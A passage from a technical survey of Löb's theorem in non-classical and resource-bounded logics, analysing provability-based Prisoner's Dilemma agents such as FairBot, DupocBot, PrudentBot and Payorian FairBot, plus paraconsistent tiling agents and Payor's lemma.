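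Adding a box and Löb's axiom directly to R avoids the arithmetic, but the usual methods work badly there. *The incompleteness of RGL* (2001) reports that axiom 4 no longer follows from Löb's axiom and has to be added separately. De Jongh's derivation of it assumes A and □(A∧□A), and infers A∧□A by taking one conjunct from each assumption, which R doesn't allow. Even with axiom 4 added, no class of the usual frames for R gives exactly the theorems of the resulting logic, RGL. The frames on which all its theorems hold also validate a conditional that RGL doesn't prove, whose two sides have no letter in common. So, unlike in GL, we can't show that a formula is provable in RGL by checking that it holds on all these frames.

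Ross Brady's arithmetic MC# uses a much weaker relevant logic, in which A→B means that the meaning of A contains that of B. In *The Consistency of Arithmetic, Based on a Logic of Meaning Containment* (2012), Brady objects to R# because it proves 100=100 → 0=0, although the meanings of numbers so far apart are unrelated. MC# replaces such conditionals with rules. It also lacks contraction and permutation, so Löb's proof fails at lines 8 and 11 unless arithmetic restores these steps for provability statements.

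Brady proves, by finitary methods, that MC# never proves both a sentence and its negation. The same method shows that whenever MC# proves A∨B, it proves A or proves B. So if MC# neither proves nor refutes a Gödel sentence G, it does not prove G∨¬G. Brady credits the idea behind this to Richard Sylvan, who suspected that Gödel's proof uses the same logical steps as the paradoxes, so that a logic designed to block the paradoxes would also block Gödel's theorems.

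### LP: valid axioms that are no use

LP has the same three values. Negation swaps true and false and leaves *both* unchanged, and conjunction takes the lower value and disjunction the higher. If A has the value *both* and B is false, then A and A⊃B hold but B doesn't, so modus ponens fails. We can add a box as in the fuzzy logics, by giving □A the lowest value A has at the accessible worlds.

In LP, all theorems of GL are still valid on GL's frames, including Löb's axiom and all the fixed points of GL. Suppose a formula is simply false at some world of an LP model on such a frame. If we make each letter simply true wherever it was both true and false, every formula that was simply true or simply false keeps its value. This gives a classical model on the same frame in which the formula is still false, so the formula can't be a theorem of GL.

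But Löb's rule fails. Take three worlds u, w and v, where w has access to u, and v has access to both. Let h have these values:

| World | h | □h | h ↔ □h |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | both | true | both |
| w | false | both | both |
| v | false | false | true |

Here ↔ is defined from ⊃. FairBot's equation holds at every world, but h fails at w and v. If we add more worlds above v, h can be false at all of them too. FairBot then defects against its copy if we read its move off the high ranks, as in GL. The equation also has the usual solution, in which h is true everywhere.

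In Löb's fifteen-line proof, let A be h and let L be □h⊃h, the fixed point from GL. L has the value "both" at u and w and the value "true" at v. The first fourteen lines, including L and □L, hold at all three worlds. Only the last step, modus ponens from □L and □L⊃A to A, has a conclusion that doesn't hold. We also can't use Löb's axiom to infer □h at v, where □(□h⊃h) holds but □h is false.

The outcome depends on which conditional the agent's definition uses. We could instead require h and □h to have exactly the same value, which means using the conditional from Meyer's proof. The extension of R with this three-valued conditional is RM3. Then h must be true at u, because □h is, and so on at every higher rank. A conditional that is less strict than RM3's but still obeys modus ponens is also enough for h to hold everywhere:

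| When A→B holds | Modus ponens | Solutions of h ↔ □h |
|---|---|---|
| A is false or both, or B is true or both (LP's ⊃) | fails | several, including some where h is false |
| A is false, or B is true or both | holds | h is true or both at every world |
| A's value is no higher than B's (RM3) | holds | h is true at every world |

In the middle row, the agent's cooperation always holds, but its defection may hold too. With RM3's conditional, Löb's axiom is also valid on these frames and can be used with modus ponens. *Crisp bi-Gödel modal logic and its paraconsistent expansion* (2022) uses the same argument for Löb's axiom, working up from the end worlds, in an extension of Gödel logic that it then develops into a paraconsistent logic. Rejecting explosion therefore does not by itself stop FairBot from cooperating with its copy, and in LP it is the loss of modus ponens that stops it.

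### Curry's paradox and Priest's argument against Löb's theorem

Priest thinks that Löb's theorem should fail in a good theory of arithmetic, and supports this by comparing the theorem with Curry's paradox. Let Tr mean "is true", and let C be the sentence "if C is true, then A", where A can be any sentence (Priest's example is "Julius Caesar was a frog"). Tr(C) is equivalent to Tr(C)→A, by the principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it says. This equivalence gives Tr(C)→(Tr(C)→A), and contraction then gives Tr(C)→A. That is equivalent to Tr(C), so modus ponens gives A.

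Löb's proof has the same structure, with provability in place of truth. Löb included a version of the paradox without the word "not" in the 1955 paper and credited the observation to the referee, who was Henkin. Yet logicians accept Löb's argument as the proof of a theorem and regard the paradox as a fallacy. The standard explanation is that the paradox's logical steps are valid but its principle about truth is wrong. One way to restrict that principle is Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages, in which each language can describe truth only for sentences of the languages below it, so no sentence like C can be formed.

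In his Inference essay, Priest replies that the two cases are not parallel. On the standard view, some instances of the principle about truth are false. But if arithmetic is sound, every instance of □A→A is true, and Löb's theorem only prevents us from proving them all. In the ordinary sense of "prove", anything proved is true by definition. Axioms for arithmetic are supposed to capture the truths of arithmetic, so Priest thinks we should look for a system that proves all these instances without proving everything. Löb's proof has to fail in such a system. Priest doubts that arithmetic would be strong enough without contraction, so he prefers to block the proof by giving up modus ponens.

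A defender of the standard view can answer that an axiom system doesn't have to capture every truth, and that by Gödel's theorem a consistent one can't. "Provable" in □A means "derivable from these particular axioms", which doesn't imply that the axioms are sound. Priest's argument is stronger if there is a single notion of proof that covers everything mathematicians can establish, including the soundness of their own methods.

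Zach Weber, commenting on the essay in Inference, shares Priest's discomfort with the standard view. Weber thinks that distinguishing two notions of provability, so that it is not provable₁ that all provable₂ sentences are true, leads to an endless series of notions and leaves unexplained why Gödel's own proof proves anything. He disagrees with Priest about modus ponens. Priest's evidence that arithmetic can do without it is a theorem about LP, the collapsing lemma, but the proof of this lemma uses mathematical induction and modus ponens, so someone who gives up modus ponens is no longer entitled to that proof.

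Classical logicians who study these systems don't have this problem. In a footnote to *On LP-Models of Arithmetic*, Paris and Sirokofskich (2008) say that they use ordinary, consistent set theory throughout. So the inconsistent arithmetics exist as mathematical objects, and we can work out what agents based on them would do. Weber's objection applies to Priest's proposal to replace classical arithmetic with an inconsistent one.

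### Arithmetics that prove every □A⊃A

We can construct one by choosing a number n of at least 1 and merging all numbers from n upwards into a single object, ∞, so that ∞+1 is ∞ again. An equation holds if its two sides denote the same object, and its negation holds if some number covered by one side differs from some number covered by the other. Equations between numbers below n behave as usual, but ∞=∞ and its negation both hold, because ∞ covers both n and n+1. By the collapsing lemma, every sentence that is true of the natural numbers also holds in this model. The set T of all sentences that hold in the model therefore contains all truths of arithmetic. It also contains many falsehoods, such as the statement that some number is its own successor, but not 0=1.

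The model is finite, so a computer can determine whether a sentence belongs to T by evaluating it in the model. Weber points out that "provable" has an unusual meaning in such a system, since little step-by-step deduction is possible without modus ponens. A FairBot based on T would evaluate a formula instead of searching for a proof, and it would always finish. Tedder adds a conditional to LP to axiomatize models of this kind.

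Because T is decidable, some arithmetical formula expresses membership in it. Write □A for the claim that A belongs to T. We can show that T contains □A⊃A for every A:

- If A belongs to T, so does ¬□A∨A, because one of its disjuncts holds.
- If A doesn't belong to T, then ¬□A is true of the natural numbers. T therefore contains ¬□A, and again ¬□A∨A.

A similar argument shows that T contains both a Gödel sentence G and its negation. If G were not in T, ¬□G would be true of the natural numbers. G is equivalent to ¬□G, so G would also be true and therefore in T. So G must be in T, which makes □G true and G false. ¬G is then true, so T contains it too.

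Paris and Sirokofskich describe all the finite models in which every truth of arithmetic holds. In each model, the numbers up to some point remain separate, though their equations may be inconsistent, and the later numbers merge into one or more cycles. Paris and Sirokofskich also refute Priest's conjecture that infinite models, like finite ones, arise by merging the elements of a classical model and perhaps making more equations inconsistent.

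### What FairBot does in such an arithmetic

Priest reports that it is unknown whether Henkin sentences are provable in these arithmetics, and credits Stewart Shapiro with raising the question. Whether two FairBots cooperate is the same question. The equation h ↔ □h doesn't settle it, because 0=0 and 0=1 are both solutions. The sentence 0=1 is a solution because it is false and not in T, so 0=1 ↔ □(0=1) is true of the natural numbers and therefore belongs to T. As with Rosser's predicate, the answer could depend on how the programmer constructs the self-reference.

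But we can work out the answer if n is no larger than the agents' code numbers. X(Y) is the sentence "X cooperates with Y", formed by putting Y's code number into X's formula. We write CooperateBot's formula as 0=0.

1. T contains the sentence that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. FB(CB) is therefore true of the natural numbers and belongs to T.
2. In the finite model, the codes of CooperateBot and FairBot are both ∞, so FB(CB) and FB(FB) have the same value.
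3. T therefore contains FB(FB), and FairBot cooperates with its copy.

This Henkin sentence is provable and true because the agents are indistinguishable in T, not because of Löb's theorem. For larger n, the second step cannot be used, and Priest's question remains open.

The same confusion makes FairBot easy to exploit. Suppose an opponent X cooperates only with CooperateBot's exact code. X(CB) is true, so T contains X(CB) and therefore X(FB). FairBot then cooperates with X, and X defects. Even DefectBot can exploit FairBot if DefectBot's programmer defines it by x≠x, which holds of ∞, instead of 0=1. A larger n would prevent these two cases, but it would not stop an opponent that cooperates exactly when some number is its own successor. This opponent always defects, but for every n, T contains the sentence that it cooperates.

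FairBot's rule gives cooperation here but leaves it open to exploitation. A stricter agent, StrictBot, could cooperate only if T contains the sentence that its opponent cooperates and does not contain the sentence that it defects. StrictBot can't be exploited, because if its opponent defects, the sentence saying so is true, so T contains it and StrictBot defects too. But when n is no larger than the agents' codes, StrictBot doesn't cooperate with its copy. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot (in the 0=1 version). Since these opponents and StrictBot are indistinguishable in T, T contains both the sentence that StrictBot cooperates with its copy and the sentence that it defects. StrictBot cooperates with very few agents, only those that cooperate with every opponent whose code is at least n.

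### When both moves are provable

These finite models are crude. Shapiro's *Incompleteness and Inconsistency* (2002) constructs an inconsistent theory closer to PA, called PA\*, by combining PA with Priest's account of truth. PA\* contains its own truth predicate and proves its own soundness and its own Gödel sentence. Shapiro presumes that it is not trivial.

Shapiro shows that the contradictions spread into elementary arithmetic. PA\* both proves and refutes some Π₀ sentences, whose quantifiers range only up to fixed limits, so a computer can check them by direct calculation. A dialetheist who considers PA\* sound must therefore accept that some number both is and is not the code of a certain derivation. PA and even Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory without induction, would then be inconsistent, because both prove every true Π₀ sentence. Shapiro calls this a bitter pill for the dialetheist,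 who may welcome the earlier results.

This matters for agents because "this program outputs 'cooperate' within a million steps" is the same kind of sentence. Consistency is enough to protect an ordinary FairBot against opponents that halt, but PA\* can prove both an opponent's actual move and the opposite move.

A FairBot that uses PA\* can therefore be exploited. PA\* both proves and refutes some Π₀ sentence, and by ordinary calculation either that sentence or its negation is false. Let S be the false one. An opponent whose formula is S, whatever agent it faces, always defects, but PA\* proves that it cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and gets 0. A dialetheist could reply that S is also true, and that the opponent therefore also cooperates. But a program that evaluates S returns one answer, and the players' payoffs depend on that answer.

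StrictBot's rule is also harder to apply in PA\*. A computer can decide what belongs to T, but PA\* has infinitely many possible proofs, so an agent generally can't confirm that no proof of defection exists. It could check only for earlier proofs of defection, as a Rosser FairBot does, but then the order in which it examines proofs can affect whether it is exploited.

### Paraconsistent tiling agents

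AI safety researchers have considered paraconsistent logic for a related problem, designing agents that build other agents. The Alignment Forum's *Tiling agents* page describes an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. If the agents reason by proof, the first can trust its successors only if it can prove that whatever they prove is true. If they all use the same theory, the first agent must prove □A→A for sentences A it hasn't proved yet, which Löb's theorem rules out. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

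*Paraconsistent Tiling Agents* is a very early draft that IAFF-User-4 linked to on 2 April 2015 and that LessWrong's *Tiling agents* page lists. It uses an arithmetic based on LP with a truth predicate, in which an agent can prove that its own theory is sound, so the Löbian obstacle seems to disappear. The agent takes an action a when it can prove a⊃G, where G is the statement that its goal is achieved.

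The draft concludes that Löb's theorem must fail in this system but leaves open which step of the proof is responsible. The three-world example above shows that the proof can fail at modus ponens alone. One guess in the draft is that the sentence A∧(A→B)→B fails. But for LP's own conditional, the sentence A∧(A⊃B)⊃B is a classical tautology and so holds in LP, even though the rule of modus ponens fails. The draft considers it more likely that a modal version of LP lacks the necessary fixed point, and notes that none of the papers on paraconsistent modal logic read so far mentioned fixed points. But GL's fixed points are still available in LP, at least when ⊃ expresses the equivalence, and arithmetic gets its fixed points from the diagonal lemma.

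This also limits what the agent gains. Suppose it proves □(a⊃G)⊃(a⊃G) and learns that its successor has a proof of a⊃G. It still needs modus ponens to conclude a⊃G. In LP this step is safe if □(a⊃G) is true and not also false, so the agent needs some assurance that its statements about proofs are consistent. Such statements can be inconsistent, as in PA\*, where a number both is and isn't the code of a derivation.

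A reader of the draft asked whether there is any class of sentences for which provability in the system guarantees truth. Without one, an agent might do no better than one that uses PA plus an axiom asserting the resulting theory's own consistency, and that theory is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. The reader mentioned the procrastination paradox, in which each agent in a sequence proves that a later one will achieve the goal, so none of them ever acts. Elsewhere in the discussion, the author remarked that almost all of the system that matters for agents is consistent, but this doesn't identify the sentences for which provability guarantees truth. If the draft's arithmetic is like Shapiro's PA\*, they don't even include all the sentences that a computer can check by direct calculation.

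Another suggestion in the discussion was to have the agent act only if it can prove

(a⊃G) ∧ ¬(a⊃¬G).

The author thought this would require G to be true and not also false. But if a is true and G is both, the formula has the value both, so it still holds. No LP formula built from a and G can rule out G being both, because a formula has the value both whenever all its letters do. To avoid acting on a contradiction, the agent has to check from outside the logic whether its theory also proves the opposite, as StrictBot does.

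## Agents that search only for short proofs

FairBot defects only if an unbounded proof search fails, but a real program must halt. Suppose the program reasons in a sound classical arithmetic S and examines only proofs of up to k symbols. Its search always ends, because there are only finitely many such proofs. Let □ₖA mean "A has a proof in S of at most k symbols". This operator satisfies even fewer laws than the boxes of the non-normal logics above.

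### What fails at a fixed length

In this small example, a proof's length is its number of lines, not symbols. The axioms are P, P→Q, Q→R and all tautologies, and the only rule is modus ponens.

| Sentence | Shortest proof | Value of □₃ |
|---|---|---|
| P, P→Q, Q→R | 1 line | true |
| Q | 3 lines | true |
| R | 5 lines | false |

Distribution fails because □₃(Q→R) and □₃Q are true but □₃R is false. Necessitation fails because R is a theorem but □₃R is false. Replacing a sentence with a provably equivalent one can also change whether its box is true, since Q and R are both theorems and therefore provably equivalent.

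The same happens in arithmetic when we count symbols. Duclaux and colleagues count the symbols in every line, so a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. For any k, a conjunction of k copies of 0=0 is therefore a theorem with no proof of length k or less. □ₖ is true of only finitely many sentences, so it does not satisfy necessitation, which even the logic N has, and it is not a provability predicate in the earlier sense.

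Löb's theorem fails at a fixed k too. S can refute □ₖ⊥ by checking every proof of length at most k, so it proves □ₖ⊥→⊥ without proving ⊥. Because S refutes □ₖ⊥, ⊥ solves the bounded Henkin equation p ↔ □ₖp. Any theorem with a proof of length at most k also solves it, so the equation has both a provable and a refutable solution, as with Rosser's predicate.

### Laws with costs

A weaker form of the laws holds if we keep track of proof lengths. In the small example, joining the one-line proof of Q→R to the three-line proof of Q and adding one line for modus ponens gives a five-line proof of R.

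| Law | Bounded version |
|---|---|
| Distribution | □ₐ(A→B) → (□ₙA → □ₛB), where s is a+n plus the cost of one use of modus ponens |
| Necessitation | if A has a proof of length a, then □ₐA has a proof of length at most e(a) |
| Axiom 4 | □ₐA → □ₜ□ₐA, where t is e(a) |

Here e(a) is the most it can cost to verify, inside S, that a proof of length a is correct.

Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded searches in a 2016 preprint, later published in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch wrote that several people had expected bounded agents to cooperate like unbounded ones, but none had shown a satisfactory proof.

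Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, state the theorem under four assumptions:

- S can express every computable function.
- S can write the number k with about log k symbols.
- Proofs in S can introduce abbreviations.
- The cost e(a) is at most a constant times a.

The second assumption is needed because a sentence about an agent with bound k has to mention k. If the only way to write k in S were as a row of k strokes, the sentence alone would be longer than k, and the agent could never find a proof of it. The 2019 version allows e to be any increasing computable function, but requires a stronger condition on the bound.

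### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let m be a bound that one can compute from k, such as k itself or k/2. Suppose that S proves, for all k above some number,

□ₘp[k] → p[k].

If m grows faster than every fixed multiple of log k, then S proves p[k] for all sufficiently large k.

S has to prove the assumption for all these k with a single proof. Separate proofs for each k are not enough, because S proves every instance of □ₖ⊥→⊥ separately. That □ₖ⊥→⊥ holds for all k expresses the consistency of S, which S cannot prove.

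Critch and colleagues state the growth condition too weakly, requiring only that m exceed some positive multiple of log k. If that multiple is small, m symbols are too few to write a sentence that mentions k. S could then prove □ₘp[k]→p[k] with p[k] as the false statement k≠k, because □ₘp[k] is always false. This does not affect their applications, where m is always k or k/2.

The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem but uses a second, much smaller bound j. When m is k or k/2, we can take j = (log₂ k)².

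1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a formula L[k] such that S proves L[k] ↔ (□ⱼL[k] → p[k]) for all k. Applying this general theorem to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k to the length of its proof.
2. Suppose □ⱼL[k]. Bounded distribution then gives a proof of □ⱼL[k]→p[k], whose length is j plus a multiple of log k.
3. By the bounded form of axiom 4, □ⱼL[k] itself has a proof of length at most e(j).
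4. Together, these give a proof of p[k] whose length is about j+e(j) plus a multiple of log k. For large k, this is less than m, so □ₘp[k] holds, and p[k] follows by assumption.
5. S has now proved □ⱼL[k]→p[k], and therefore L[k], for all large k. This is a single proof of some fixed length N. For a particular k, L[k] has a proof of length N plus a multiple of log k. This is less than j once k is large enough, so □ⱼL[k] holds, and p[k] follows.

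The proofs have to fit under two length bounds, j and m. In step 5, j must be large enough for a fixed proof and a few mentions of k. In step 4, m must be large enough for a proof of length j, the verification of that proof and a few more steps. Distribution fails at every fixed bound, but each use of it raises the required bound by a known amount, and the number of uses does not grow with k. A large enough bound is therefore sufficient.

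The bounded Henkin equation also has only one kind of solution if we consider all k together. If S proves p[k] ↔ □ₖp[k] for all k with a single proof, then by the theorem it proves p[k] for all large k. The sentence ⊥ is no longer a solution, because S cannot prove for all k at once that □ₖ⊥ is false.

### Two bounded FairBots

The bounded version of FairBot is DupocBot(k), short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Let p[k] be the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy. The program's definition lets S prove □ₖp[k]→p[k] for all k. The theorem with m equal to k then implies that p[k] is true for all sufficiently large k, so both copies cooperate.

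If the two programs have different code, let p[k] be the statement that both cooperate. Adding a few lines to a proof of p[k] gives a proof of each program's cooperation. We let m be k/2 so that, for large k, the proof with these extra lines still fits within length k. The theorem then implies again that both programs cooperate.

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two copies would do. About 95% wrongly predicted that the search would run out and both would defect, usually because they thought each program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves, and so on without end. The actual proof avoids this regress because L[k] refers to itself.

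For small k, both copies do defect. Ten characters are too few even to write that DupocBot(10) cooperates with its copy, let alone to prove it. DupocBot(10) also defects against CooperateBot, for the same reason. But like FairBot, DupocBot(k) is unexploitable for every k, because S is sound.

Trying every string takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But the theorem does not depend on the search order, so a programmer can have DupocBot try promising proofs first. If the first string it tries is the proof that it cooperates with its copy, both copies finish almost at once.

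The theorem also covers agents that act partly at random. Critch and colleagues describe an agent that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least ½, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q−1, or q² if their random choices are independent. When q is 0.99, this is at least 98%. The losses don't accumulate as they did for the FairBots with imperfect hardware in Łukasiewicz logic, because each agent tests whether the probability reaches q, which has the same effect as putting a threshold into the equation.

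### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot(k), for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", defects if it finds a short proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies with a large k defect against each other, even though CupodBot(k) seems the friendlier of the two programs because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. A short proof that CupodBot(k) defects against its copy would make it do so, and by the bounded Löb theorem it therefore does when k is large.

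Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. The symmetry between the two programs is not enough to prove this. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other but leaves the proof checker unchanged, so one of the two statements might be easier to prove than the other.

Duclaux and colleagues made the proof system symmetric. Their system S is Peano arithmetic with two extra constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The exchange would leave a program's code number unchanged, so they refer to programs with terms that contain the constants. Exchanging the constants then turns the name of DupocBot(k) into the name of CupodBot(k).

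The result follows in three steps:

1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Exchanging the constants turns this statement into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot is trying to prove. Either both searches succeed or both fail.
2. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system.
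3. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k, and the unbounded programs do the same. Their equations in GL are a ↔ □b and b ↔ ¬□¬a, which make a false and b true from rank 1 on.

In a system that specifies which action is 0, the two proofs need not have the same length, and step 1 no longer applies. Soundness still prevents both searches from succeeding, but one might succeed. The outcome could therefore also be mutual cooperation, if only DupocBot's search succeeds, or mutual defection, if only CupodBot's does.

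| Match | Very small k | Large k |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot v. its copy | both defect | both cooperate |
| DupocBot v. CooperateBot | DupocBot defects | both cooperate |
| DupocBot v. DefectBot | both defect | both defect |
| CupodBot v. its copy | both cooperate | both defect |
| CupodBot v. DefectBot | CupodBot cooperates | both defect |
| DupocBot v. CupodBot | only CupodBot cooperates | only CupodBot cooperates |

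### What Lean has checked

Critch and colleagues assumed that the length needed to verify a proof is at most a constant times the proof's own length. For their own S, Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This is still enough for Löb's argument, which verifies only proofs of length about j. If j is (log k)² and e(j) is j¹⁶, step 4 has to fit a proof of length (log k)³² within a bound of about k. The proof fits once k is large enough, because k eventually outgrows any power of log k.

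"Eventually" can mean only at very large k. If we ignore constants and smaller terms, k overtakes (log k)³² for good at k = 2²⁵⁶, which has 78 digits. With linear costs, k would only have to overtake (log k)², which it does for good at k = 16. Neither number is an estimate of the k at which DupocBots start to cooperate, since a shorter proof may exist and a different choice of j would change the calculation.

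The theorem proves that a threshold exists but does not give its value. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem. Levine suggests starting with a weak system and two specific agents, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. Another question is whether the threshold grows only polynomially with the length of the agents' descriptions.

Duclaux and colleagues formalised their results in about 159,000 lines of Lean. Some 96,000 of them prove the bounded form of axiom 4, so DupocBot's cooperation with its copy is an unconditional theorem for this S. Language models wrote most of the code, but Lean's kernel checks every proof, and a reader has to trust only ten definitions, such as those of proof length and of what a program plays. Lean checks proofs about how the searches end rather than running them, which would take far too long.

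The work also corrected a claim by Critch and colleagues that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Any proof that DIMCID defects gives a slightly longer proof of this conditional, because it contradicts "I cooperate". A short enough proof that DIMCID defects therefore makes it defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, it follows that for large k DIMCID defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot.

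### When an agent has to prove that a search fails

Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. The other nine outcomes depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search of length k fails.

A proof of what an agent does may have to be longer than k, the limit on its search. Consider a program that searches for a proof in S, of length at most k, that it defects against its copy. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects, but S has no proof of this of length k or less. The statement g that the program defects is a bounded Gödel sentence, with g ↔ ¬□ₖg. Unlike the ordinary Gödel sentence, g is provable in S, by checking every candidate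 proof of length at most k, but the proof is longer than k.

One of the nine undecided pairings is DupocBot against a program that cooperates unless it proves, within length k, that its opponent is CupodBot. DupocBot is not CupodBot, so the search fails and the program cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, within length k, that the program cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues connect the nine undecided pairings to the statement that no proof in S of length n or less derives a contradiction. S proves this statement for each n, and Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least nᶜ symbols, for some constant c above 0. It is an open question whether about n symbols are enough, and an agent that found the proof it needs in one of these pairings would settle it.

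PrudentBot has the same difficulty, because it must prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, and DupocBot does so only because its search fails. Critch and colleagues left open whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* has included a note since 2021 that bounded versions of its results had yet to be proved. Duclaux and colleagues define a PrudentBot that runs both of its searches in S, looking for proofs of length at most k. Whether it cooperates with DupocBot or a copy of itself depends on the open question.

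A longer second search would avoid this. Suppose that PrudentBot allows enough symbols for the DefectBot test to cover a check of every proof of length up to k. S can show for all k at once that the test succeeds against DupocBot(k):

- If DupocBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, the complete check is itself a proof that DupocBot defects.
- If DupocBot did find one, S would be inconsistent, and a short proof of anything would exist, including that DupocBot defects.

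The equations for the match then reduce to those for two DupocBots, and both agents cooperate for large k. DupocBot doesn't have to go through the enormous check, because there is a short general argument that one exists.

PrudentBot's original design achieves the same result without the longer search. If it makes the DefectBot test in S+1, which is S with an axiom stating that S is consistent, one short proof shows that DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot for every k. Applying this proof to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k to its length, so it fits within the length limit k once k is large. This PrudentBot also cooperates with its copy for large k. It defects against CooperateBot at every k, because S+1 is sound and so cannot prove that CooperateBot defects.

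## Designing agents that do not need Löb's theorem

Two copies of FairBot rely on Löb's theorem, or on some peculiarity of the theory, to make the right Henkin sentence provable. A programmer can avoid this dependence either by changing what the agent tries to prove, so that a simpler lemma replaces Löb's theorem, or by having the agent run its opponent's program instead of proving things about it.

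### Payor's lemma

The simpler lemma is James Payor's. It states that if □(□x→x)→x is a theorem, then so is x. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, gives essentially this proof:

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | weakening |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | monotonicity, from 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | transitivity, from 2 and 3 |
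| 5 | □(□x → x) | necessitation, from 4 |
| 6 | x | modus ponens, from 5 and 3 |

Critch obtains line 2 from necessitation and distribution, but monotonicity is enough. Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so Payor's lemma assumes more than Löb's theorem does. In return, its proof needs much less:

| | Löb's proof | Payor's lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary sentence L | yes | no |
| Condition on □ besides necessitation | distribution and axiom 4 | monotonicity |
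| Permutation and contraction | yes | no |
| Weakening | no | yes |
| Transitivity and modus ponens | yes | yes |

Critch and colleagues had conjectured that Löb's theorem can be proved without L, by a proof that refers to itself as a whole. Payor's lemma avoids L in a different way, because the agent's definition already gives the sentence x the necessary self-reference.

### Agents that use the lemma

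Critch applies the lemma to groups. Let A, B and C each state that one of three agents cooperates, and let E be A∧B∧C. Each agent may use its own proof system, and □E means that all three systems prove E. An agent cooperates if its system proves □E→E, which means "if we can all prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does". Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, interprets this conditional to mean that the group is trustworthy. The three agents' definitions together imply □(□E→E)→E, so by the lemma E is a theorem and everyone cooperates.

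Without contraction there are two conjunctions, as in the fuzzy logics, and it matters which one E uses. We can prove the weak conjunction A∧B from a premise if we can prove A from it and also prove B from it. The strong conjunction A⊙B needs separate premises for A and for B. Suppose the agents all use the same box, so that each agent's cooperation follows from one copy of □(□E→E). If E is a weak conjunction, one copy is enough for E too, and the lemma applies. If E is A⊙B⊙C, we need three copies, so we don't get line 3. The agents can fix this by replacing □E in their test with □E⊙□E⊙□E. This combined box also satisfies monotonicity and necessitation, and the three definitions give line 3 for it.

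For two players, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes a slightly different agent, the Payorian FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates whenever its own cooperation is provable. If two such agents play each other, their moves satisfy

A ↔ □(□A→B) and B ↔ □(□B→A).

They cooperate by much the same argument:

1. A→(□B→A) is an instance of weakening, so monotonicity gives □A→□(□B→A).
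2. By B's definition, this means □A→B.
3. Necessitation gives □(□A→B), which is A's condition for cooperating. So A is a theorem, and by symmetry B is too.

The proof is even shorter against an ordinary FairBot, because FairBot's definition, B ↔ □A, already contains □A→B and step 3 applies immediately. Mutual cooperation here requires only necessitation and modus ponens, and it holds even when the provability predicate is a Rosser predicate for which two FairBots would defect against each other.

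*Is there only one FairBot?* points out that in GL the Payorian FairBot, defined by A ↔ □(□A→B), is equivalent to the ordinary FairBot, defined by A ↔ □B. Substituting □B for A in the first definition leaves □B ↔ □(□□B→B) to prove. The left-to-right direction is weakening under a box. The other direction uses axiom 4 to get from □□B→B to □B→B, and then Löb's axiom. In logics without these axioms, the two agents can behave differently.

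### Where the lemma holds

The lemma holds in every classical modal logic with necessitation and monotonicity, including MN, which lacks distribution. In the two-world frame where every non-empty set is a neighbourhood, the equation x ↔ □(□x→x) has only the solution ⊤, whereas Henkin's equation has both ⊤ and ⊥. Because the lemma applies to any Rosser predicate that satisfies monotonicity, copies of either new agent cooperate under such a predicate, however the programmer has ordered the proofs.

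The lemma also holds in S, the modal system without contraction in which two copies of FairBot defect. Let x be fp x.□(□x→x), the sentence that such an agent cooperates with its copy. To prove x, we unfold it and look for a proof of □x→x, which means deriving x from □x. We then unfold x again and remove the box from both sides, which leaves us to derive □x→x from x. This follows by weakening, so the search ends, whereas the search for a proof of FairBot's sentence loops forever.

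Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics also satisfy the lemma's requirements, with the belief operator as the box. Agents that reason in them can therefore cooperate with their copies if they use Payor's condition instead of FairBot's.

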